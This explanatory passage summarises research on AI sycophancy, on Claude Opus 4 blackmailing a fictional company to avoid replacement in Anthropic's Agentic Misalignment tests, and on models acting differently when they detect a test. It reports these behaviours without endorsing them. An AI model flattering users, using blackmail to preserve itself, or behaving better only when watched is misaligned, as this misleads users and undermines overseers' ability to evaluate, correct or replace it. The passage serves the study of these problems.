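*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In a study published in *Science* in 2026, Myra Cheng and others found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants who received sycophantic replies became less willing to repair a conflict and more convinced that they were right, yet they rated those replies more highly. Training on such ratings would reward sycophancy. The comparison with people shows that models agree too readily, but it doesn't measure how much an answer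 would change if someone with a different opinion asked the same question.

A model's behaviour can also depend on whether a situation looks like a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could use blackmail to avoid being replaced, and told it to first consider whether the scenario was real. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was a test. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

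Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem came closer to testing the conclusion directly in 2025. They found internal signals associated with awareness of being tested in reasoning models, then strengthened or weakened them. This changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A developer therefore cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that every model behaves better when it detects a test.
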